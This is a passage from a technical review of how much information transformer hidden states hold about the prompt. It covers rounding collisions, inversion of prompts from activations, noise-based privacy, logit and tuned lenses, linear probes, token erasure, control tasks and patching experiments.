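A vector with 4 bits per coordinate can still store 16,384 bits, so lack of space didn't cause these collisions. The rounding used one step size for all coordinates in a layer, based on the largest coordinate, so any coordinate less than a fifteenth as large became zero. Trained models have a few extreme coordinates, so this probably erased much of the content in the others. Von Strauss notes that a less crude method would distort the vectors less.

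### Distinct, separated and decodable

Two prompts have distinct vectors if the vectors differ at all. They are separated if the difference is large enough to be detectable despite the errors that occur in practice, and decodable if some practical method can find the prompt from the vector. A cryptographic hash, which turns a document into a short code, shows that separated outputs can still be hard to decode. The codes of two different documents usually differ in about half their bits, but the only practical way to recover an unknown document from its code is to try candidates.

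Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) show in *Transformers need glasses!* that distinct prompts can have nearly identical final vectors. They compare a sequence with a copy that repeats its last token once more, and prove that the final vectors of the two become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that the effect of position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference was close to the limit of machine precision at about 50 repeated digits, but it shrank more slowly with varied digits.

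For example, suppose a head attends equally to a start token and 50 copies of the token "1". Adding another "1" lowers the start token's weight from 1/51 to 1/52, a change of about 0.0004. Rounding a value near 1 to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4 per cent, about ten times as much, so rounding can erase a difference this small.

In a related task, Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a series of ones that ended in a zero. It began to answer "one" when the series reached about 300 digits. In Gemma, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. In rank collapse, the vectors at different positions become alike as depth increases. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) proves that rank collapse implies the effect Barbero and colleagues describe, but not the reverse.

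Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small the smallest distance rose with prompt length at first and then levelled off, rather than shrinking. But they used sampled text, which rarely contains long repetitions. Von Strauss found that, in the least sensitive 1 per cent of pairs, the last vector moved less per changed token as prompts became longer.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe or an inversion method fails, the information can't be missing from the hidden state. This follows in exact arithmetic, but in a real model the difference between two prompts' hidden states may be so small that rounding removes it.

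### Inversion by gradient descent

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) shows how a search can fail even when the answer is unique. Like SipIt, its method uses the vectors at all positions and recovers one token at a time. It adjusts an artificial embedding by gradient descent until the model's output is close to the stored vector. It then looks up the real tokens nearest to that embedding, runs them through the model in order of distance, and accepts the first whose output matches the stored vector. If none matches, it takes the nearest token.

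They tested ten-token prompts from web text on GPT-2 Small's last layer:

| Maximum steps | Candidates checked | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but they also increased the number of steps. In a separate test with 2,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, the method recovered about 84 per cent, so extra steps may explain about half of the gain between the last two rows. Checking 10,000 candidates also means trying up to a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary. SipIt, which tests real tokens throughout its search, recovered all 100 prompts in their comparison and took only 0.65 seconds per token.

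Most errors involved common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their embeddings lie close together, so a small error in the artificial embedding can lead to the wrong token. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover.

The errors came from the search, not from collisions. When every recovered token was correct, the total squared error between the recomputed and stored vectors was around 10⁻¹¹. After a wrong token, the error was about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the prompt. An attacker can therefore tell whether a recovery succeeded without knowing the original text. Słowikowski and Majewski didn't test whether their method works on noisy vectors.

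### Adding noise to hide the prompt

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) tested whether noise can hide a prompt without ruining the model's predictions. Bell added Gaussian noise to the last-position vector at one layer, using prompts of 32 or 64 tokens. An attacker then tried to pick the right prompt from about 50,000 candidates. Bell counted a setting as moderately useful if the model's top prediction stayed the same at least half the time, and as moderately private if the best attack succeeded at most half the time.

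None of the 1,536 noise settings, tested across 32 model-layer combinations in five models, met both conditions. None did even when Bell required the top prediction to survive only a fifth of the time. When Bell lowered that requirement to a tenth, three settings met both conditions, all in early layers of GPT-2 Small.

Picking one of 50,000 prompts takes 15.6 bits, far less than reconstructing an unknown prompt. By Shannon's formula, that much information can survive noise far stronger than the signal. An ordinary model's later layers were never trained on noisy vectors and probably fail at much lower noise levels. Training with noise might help, but even the coarse reads in Murphy's retrained GPT-2 could carry far more than 15.6 bits.

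Bell also proves a limit for Gaussian noise. Suppose we rescale the vector so that the prediction is equally sensitive to changes in every direction. To a first approximation, keeping the expected change in the prediction below *K* nats limits the total noise variance to 2*K*. With *d* directions, at least one then has a variance of no more than 2*K*/*d*. If two vectors differ by ρ in that direction, the squared difference divided by the noise variance is at least

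$$\frac{\rho^2 d}{2K}$$

Wider vectors are therefore harder to protect for the same loss in prediction quality. Bell cautions that there may be no two real prompts that differ in exactly that direction, so the proof doesn't by itself explain the experimental result.

The attacker's success depends heavily on the method used. On Mistral-7B, Bell concentrated the noise in 128 directions chosen to disrupt comparisons. An attacker who picked the nearest candidate by ordinary distance then succeeded only 7 per cent of the time. The same attack succeeded 93 to 95 per cent of the time against other types of noise with a similar effect on predictions. An attacker who knew which directions contained the noise and ignored them succeeded every time.

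Bell then trained networks to reconstruct 32-token prompts from GPT-2 Small's middle layer. One that received only the last vector got 7.8 per cent of tokens right and no complete prompt, even without noise. One that received the vectors at all positions did much better:

| Noise | Whole prompts recovered | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Equal in all coordinates | 22.6% | 95.3% |
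| Stronger in coordinates that affect prediction less | 0% | 1.1% |

The last two rows use the same noise setting but very different amounts of noise. In the last row, Bell divided the variance in each coordinate by a measure of how strongly that coordinate affects the prediction. This measure averaged about 0.00026 in a model of the same width that Bell trained separately, which would make the noise thousands of times more powerful. Bell's formula puts the damage to prediction at 9,600 nats, far outside the range where the formula is accurate, so the noise almost certainly destroyed the prediction as well as the prompt.

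The failure with a single vector doesn't show that the prompt was missing from it, since a larger network or more training might recover more. But this is the only one of these experiments that tries to recover the prompt from a single vector, which is possible in principle under the theorem. SipIt needs the vectors at all positions, although Bell describes it as recovering a prompt from its last vector.

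### Directions used for prediction

The information that identifies a prompt may lie outside the directions that most affect next-token prediction. Bell computed the gradient of the loss at a middle layer for many texts and found the 128 directions in which small changes affected the loss most. For ten models, Bell then measured how much of the distance between a prompt and its nearest neighbour lay in those directions.

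The share was close to √(128/*d*), or about 18 per cent at a width of 4,096. A random set of 128 directions would give the same share if the differences between prompts were spread evenly over the space. The differences therefore seem neither concentrated in the sensitive directions nor absent from them, and most of what distinguishes prompts lies outside them.

The large models can evidently predict well from the other directions, even though small changes in them have less effect than changes in the 128 sensitive ones. When Bell removed the sensitive directions from Mistral-7B's vectors, the predicted distribution changed by only 0.06 nats, measured by KL divergence. In Qwen3-14B, it changed by 0.20 nats. Keeping only the sensitive directions changed the large models' predictions by 5 to 10 nats. The comparison is uneven, though, because removing the sensitive directions leaves nearly 4,000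 of Mistral's dimensions, while keeping only them leaves 128. In the GPT-2 models, removing the sensitive directions changed the predictions more than keeping only them did.

The choice of directions is also uncertain. For models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Bell used only 200 gradients, and different halves of the data gave different directions. The top 128 directions accounted for over 99 per cent of the gradients' total power in three of these models, but 200 gradients span at most 200 directions, so the top 128 must account for at least 64 per cent in any model.

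Bell also trained a model designed to keep the two kinds of information apart. The model predicts from a narrow part of each vector and uses a wide part as memory. With noise added, it met both the usefulness and the privacy conditions, but it predicted text much less well. Its loss was between 5.80 and 6.08 nats per token across versions, compared with 4.23 for an ordinary model with about the same number of parameters.

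## Reading tokens from activations with probes, and what success shows

SipIt identifies each token by running the model on one candidate after another. It is quicker to give a stored vector to a decoder that predicts the token in one step. Some decoders only compare the vector with a table already in the model, while others are separately trained neural networks. Not all decoders are designed to recover the same token, so their failures are easy to misread.

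### Five kinds of decoder

| Decoder | Trained part | Target | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest embedding | None | Current token | The vector is no longer close to the token's embedding |
| Logit lens | None | Next token | The unembedding can't read a prediction at this layer |
| Tuned lens | A matrix and an offset for each layer | The model's own next-token prediction | No linear adjustment makes the prediction readable |
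| Linear probe | A direction for each token | Current, earlier or next token | Training found no direction that picks out the token |
| Nonlinear probe | A small neural network | Current, earlier or next token | This network didn't find the token with this much data |

None of these failures proves that the vector lacks the information. In the toy model, for example, nearest-embedding search does worse than a decoder that has the full table of vectors.

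The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to a middle layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

$$z_i^{(\ell)} = U\,N(h_i^{(\ell)})$$

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and found that in GPT-2 the decoded predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found it much less reliable in other models. On their example text, it gave no sensible predictions in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. If a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the logit lens is almost the same as a nearest-embedding search, so it may return either the current token or the next one.

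It also favours some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many positions and compared them with the final layer's averages. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits. KL divergence is the number of extra bits needed to encode data with a code designed for the wrong distribution. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small Pythia model and a much larger one differed by only 0.0068 bits.

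The tuned lens, their alternative, adjusts the vector before decoding it:

$$z_i^{(\ell)} = U\,N(A_\ell h_i^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ are trained to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in every model tested. But its training target is the model's own prediction, so it isn't trained to extract anything else. If the model reads "cat" and predicts "sat", a perfect tuned lens returns "sat", which doesn't show that the vector has lost "cat".

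The tuned lens may also do poorly on non-text positions. *LatentLens* (2026) tested it on vectors representing parts of a picture in four models that accept images. The tuned lens was 1.8 percentage points better than the logit lens in one model and worse in the other three.

A linear probe scores each token by taking the dot product of the activation vector with a direction learned for that token. The training labels determine what the probe predicts, so researchers can use the same vectors to train one probe for the current token and another for the previous one. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe over the whole vocabulary has 525 million weights per layer, compared with 16.8 million in the tuned lens's matrix, so it needs far more data.

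A large enough nonlinear probe could in principle read anything the vector determines, but training may not find the right weights. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared linear probes with nonlinear probes that had one hidden layer. The nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate than the linear one in one transformer (96.9 per cent against 96.1), but less accurate in another that was trained differently (52.5 per cent against 56.0).

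### From a probe's loss to bits

A probe's loss on new data gives a lower bound on how much information the vector holds about a token. Let *X* be the token and *Y* the vector. Given *Y*, the true probabilities of the tokens are $p(x \mid Y)$, and the probe's estimates are $q(x \mid Y)$. The probe's cross-entropy, *L*, is the average number of bits needed to encode the token with the probe's estimates. It has two parts:

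$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(X \mid Y)\big] = H(X \mid Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid Y)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid Y)\big)\big]$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains for a perfect decoder. The second is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's estimates, which can't be negative. *L* is therefore at least *H*(*X* | *Y*), and since *I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*),

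$$I(X;Y) \ge H(X) - L$$

Suppose all of Llama 3's tokens are equally likely, so that *H*(*X*) is 17 bits. If a probe has a loss of 3 bits on held-out data, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of 1/8, then the vector holds at least 17 − 3 = 14 bits of information about the token.

The figure of 14 bits assumes that all tokens are equally likely. In ordinary text, common tokens are easy to guess without the vector. If the entropy of the token distribution is 10.5 bits, as Erdogan and colleagues measured for a smaller vocabulary, the same loss shows only that the vector holds at least 7.5 bits. The loss also has to be measured on data that the probe didn't train on. A probe with half a billion weights could memorize its training examples and reach a loss near zero on them, which would wrongly suggest that the vector holds all 17 bits.

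Papers often report accuracy instead of loss. Fano's inequality gives a similar bound from the error rate *e*:

$$H(X \mid Y) \le h(e) + e\,\log_2(|V|-1)$$

Here *h*(*e*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability *e*. A probe that is right 80 per cent of the time leaves at most 0.72 + 0.2 × 17, or 4.1 bits, of uncertainty about the token. If all tokens are equally likely, the vector must then hold at least 17 − 4.1, or 12.9 bits, of information about the token.

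Neither bound can show that the vector lacks information about the token. A probe with a loss of 17 bits doesn't guarantee that the vector holds any such information, but the vector may still determine the token completely.

When the target is an earlier token, the bound also includes what the current token reveals about that target. For example, "York" makes "New" likely even if attention moves no information from the earlier position. A probe trained on the current token's embedding shows how much can be guessed this way, and only an improvement over that probe is evidence that attention supplied information about the earlier token.

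Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, estimate mutual information without a probe, from how similar the vectors for different texts are. They find that information about the next token peaks before the last layers. For GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned on an arithmetic task, their estimate fell from 0.33 in layer 11 to 0.15 in layer 12, though predictions from both layers were always right on the familiar form of the task. With 13 equally likely answers, a vector that always yields the right one must hold at least log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits, of information about the answer. The estimates may be useful for comparing layers, but they can't be literal amounts of information, and the fall doesn't show that the last layer lost any.

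### Token erasure

In 2024, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of Llama models, with separate probes for the current token, each of the three tokens before it, and the next token. They trained each probe on about 428,000 tokens of varied text.

On ordinary text, the probes for the current and previous tokens gradually became less accurate with depth, while the probe for the next token improved. The decline was much sharper at the last token of a name or a multi-token word. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon could not recover either "Star" or "Wars" from the vector at "Wars". Feucht and colleagues call this erasure. They place it around layer 10 of 32 in Llama-2-7b, and it also occurs in Llama-3-8b. At one-token names, the probes could still recover the previous token.

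The first tests used 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b answered correctly and 5,495 that Llama-3-8b did. The pattern also appeared at names in Wikipedia articles and at the ends of about 80,000 multi-token words, so the short templates of the factual prompts don't explain it. The probes' training data doesn't seem to explain it either, since sequences from names were about as common in that data as other sequences, and the first and middle tokens of names showed a much weaker decline.

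The probes had little data for individual tokens. The 428,000 examples average about three per token in Llama 3's vocabulary, and many rare tokens would have had none. This could lower accuracy at every layer, but it doesn't easily explain a sharp drop from one layer to another, because the tokens are the same at both. The shortage may still contribute to the drop if tokens become harder to read and the probe needs more examples to learn to identify them.

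Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the pieces of a word with a representation of the whole. They tried to find this implicit vocabulary by searching text for sequences whose tokens became harder to read between layers 1 and 9. Of the sequences they found in Wikipedia, 44.9 per cent were multi-token words or names in Llama-2-7b, but only 5 per cent were in Llama-3-8b. The search also found fewer than 2 per cent of all the multi-token words, partly because it kept only sequences that occurred more than once. Token information is therefore erased at the ends of words on average, but the erasure doesn't reliably show where a particular word begins and ends.

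Other research supports the idea that a whole word takes the place of its pieces. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues report in *From Tokens to Words* (2024) that a representation of the whole word emerges at its last token. Busigin and Pinter found that early attention plays a special part in this process. In Llama-2-7B, copying the second layer's attention output between runs had about eight times as much effect on split words as on ordinary pairs of words such as "the cat" and "a cat". A single direction in the early layers also predicted whether the model would rebuild a word. When a success was compared with a failure, the success scored higher along this direction 94 per cent of the time for isolated words and 97 per cent in natural text.

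*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) comes closest to a later replication, though it covers far more models and addresses a slightly different question. Li and Subramani trained probes on 25 models, including Llama-3.1-8B, to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, linear probes were 80 to 100 per cent accurate in early layers and became less accurate with depth, though large text-generating models kept more of the information. Accuracy fell most in Turkish, from 95 to 25 per cent. Probes could still tell in all layers whether a word was plural or in the past tense.

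These results confirm the gradual decline but not the sharp drop at the ends of words, because Li and Subramani averaged over all words and didn't test the pieces of words separately. Li and Subramani also point out that there are far more dictionary forms than grammatical categories, and that rare words account for most of the errors. The difficulty of the task may therefore explain part of the contrast.

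*TIDE* (2026) treats the decline as a weakness of the standard design, which supplies the token's identity only once, at the bottom of the network. It adds a memory that gives every layer direct access to the current token. Better performance from such a model wouldn't by itself prove that ordinary models lose the token, because reading it from a mixed vector may just be harder than receiving it separately.

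### Hard to read but still determined

The injectivity theorem implies that, in exact arithmetic, the last vector almost surely determines the whole prompt. Erasure is compatible with this because Feucht and colleagues used only linear decoders, and the theorem allows any decoder, however complicated.

Suppose a vector has two coordinates, each 1 or −1. If the token is "cat", the signs match, so the vector is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). If the token is "sat", they differ, so it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The context determines which of the two vectors occurs, and all four are equally likely. The product of the coordinates is always 1 for "cat" and −1 for "sat", so the vector holds the full bit of information about which token it is.

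No straight line separates the two tokens, and the best one classifies three of the four vectors correctly. A probe that turns a linear score into probabilities does worse. Each coordinate is positive equally often for both tokens, so the probe minimizes its loss by giving each token a probability of one half. That loss is 1 bit, so the lower bound on the information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, although the true figure is 1 bit.

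Layers could produce such codes because feed-forward layers combine tokens nonlinearly. If the vector at "Wars" comes to represent the film series, recovering the word "Star" from it may require a lookup that no linear probe can perform. Training larger nonlinear probes on the same vectors would test this idea, and they might recover more than Li and Subramani's nonlinear probes did. Those were slightly more accurate than the linear ones at most depths, but they had only 64 hidden units, so the scores for all the dictionary forms depended on just 64 numbers.

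A probe's failure also doesn't show whether the token is just hard to decode or has been lost to rounding. For the ends of words, "less linearly readable" is more accurate than "erased".

### Control tasks

A probe's success can mislead, because a powerful probe can learn arbitrary links between vectors and labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. When predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear probes with similar accuracy. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), we can't tell whether a probe relied on the property being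 tested or on spurious features when its selectivity is low.

That reading doesn't suit token identity. Li and Subramani's control labels depend only on the form of the word, so a probe can predict them only if the word can be identified from the vector. Success on the control task is therefore evidence that the word is readable. They found that selectivity for dictionary forms was close to zero at all depths, and concluded that surface correlations explain most of the early accuracy. This low selectivity casts doubt on whether the vector groups "walk" with "walked", but not on whether "walked" can be identified from it.

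Two critiques of control tasks support this interpretation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights, so the score depends on the vectors as well as the probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues note in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the best strategy for a control task is to memorize a label for each word and guess the most common label for new ones. This is a flaw when studying grammar, but recognizing each word is exactly what a probe for token identity is meant to do.

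*Refit the Probe* used a different control, which breaks every link between vectors and labels by swapping the labels of whole sequences with those of other sequences. On a task with two possible answers, the control probes were about 50 per cent accurate, while the real ones were at least 99.97 per cent accurate. This shows that the real probes didn't succeed by memorizing the training set, though testing them on held-out data already mostly rules that out.

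### Readable information that the model doesn't use

Controls can show that a vector contains information, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. In an ablation, researchers remove part of the network and see whether the output changes. In patching, they replace that part's activations with those from a run on another input. If the model uses that part, its answer should shift towards the answer for the other input.

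Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, compared probing and patching on a task with a known formula. They trained small transformers, with 10 layers and a width of 384, to find one digit of a number *N* written in base *B*:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

*D* is the position of the digit, counted from zero on the right. For 345 in base 10 and *D* = 1, the formula divides 345 by 10, rounds 34.5 down to 34, and takes the remainder after dividing by 10, which is 4. Numbers ran from 0 to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. Three separately trained models averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of number and base absent from training.

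Linear probes suggested that the models follow the formula step by step. At the position of *D*, which comes after *N* and *B* in the prompt, a probe in the first layer recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly. Two layers later, probes accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in $N/B^D$, both before and after rounding down, compared with 50 per cent for a linear formula using only *N*, *B* and *D*.

Patching gave a different result. At every layer, Darade and Thorat replaced everything the answer positions read from the position of *D* with the corresponding vectors from another prompt. If the models read $N/B^D$ there, patching in vectors from a prompt with a different *N* should change the answer.

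| Difference in the other prompt | Original answer kept | Other prompt's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| *N* only | 100% | 0% |
| *B* only | 100% | 0% |
| *D* only | 0% | 99.84% |

The answer positions therefore used only *D* from this position, although the quotient could also be read from its vectors. When Darade and Thorat blocked these reads in the last six of the ten layers, accuracy stayed at 99.75 per cent. Blocking them in only the first two layers lowered accuracy to 73 per cent. A wider search showed that *N*, *B* and *D* reach the answer positions by mostly separate routes and combine there.

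Probes could already read some of the quantities fairly well from networks with random weights, so part of the probes' success came from the architecture and the data. Darade and Thorat also suggest that, because every position uses the same weights, calculations useful at one position may run at others as a by-product.

This is a clear counterexample to the idea that models must use whatever a probe can read, but it doesn't show how often language models leave such information unused. The experiment covers one arithmetic task and a few small networks. Darade and Thorat didn't work out how the answer positions combine their inputs, so the models may still compute the quotient there.

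In split words, by contrast, Llama-2-7B uses an earlier piece that linear probes soon have trouble finding at the end of the word. Patching the attention output changes which word the model rebuilds, which shows that it uses that piece. A token may thus have affected the output even if probes can't read it in a late layer, and may be irrelevant to the output even if they can.

### Keeping and removing old information

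Training gives a model little reason to delete harmless information. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher trained toy transformers on sequences from a random process with a hidden state. The result of a simulated coin toss affected the process for a time and then stopped mattering. The result remained readable in the residual stream long afterwards, although the models had been expected to drop it once it became useless.

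To check that the models no longer used the coin's result, the researcher removed the direction between the average vectors for the two results. This raised the loss while the coin still mattered and had no effect later. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction can't establish whether a model needs the information, because other directions may carry it too. Here the conclusion is also supported by the experiment's design, which made later tokens independent of the coin.

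Narrowing the stream alone didn't remove the coin, perhaps because attention could read it again from the earlier text. When there were many coins, spread over six periods, the narrower models lost the oldest ones first. This suggests that useless information persists until other content competes for the space. But all the coins compared had become useless, so the result doesn't show whether a model short of space would lose useless information before useful information. Toy models also don't show how narrow a language model's stream would have to be before it started to lose information.

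Models sometimes remove what they have written to the stream. Elhage and colleagues saw only hints of this, but in 2023 other researchers found a clear case in a four-layer language model. One head in the first layer wrote a vector that stayed almost unchanged through the second layer. Six heads in the third layer then wrote a vector close to its negative, cancelling about 90 per cent of it. The cancellation was consistent across 300 texts. Most of it disappeared when the researchers removed the first-layer head's output from the six heads' value inputs, so the six heads were responding to that output.

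This removal can mislead anyone who decodes a single component with the unembedding matrix. On four prompts, the first head's output seemed to support the correct next token. But this apparent support stayed the same when the researchers gave the head unrelated text, and later heads cancelled most of it.

The case involves one head in one small model, and that head seemed to carry information about position rather than token identity. Cancelling that head's output also clears only the directions it used. The six heads could have copied the information into other directions, where a probe trained on the original directions wouldn't find it.
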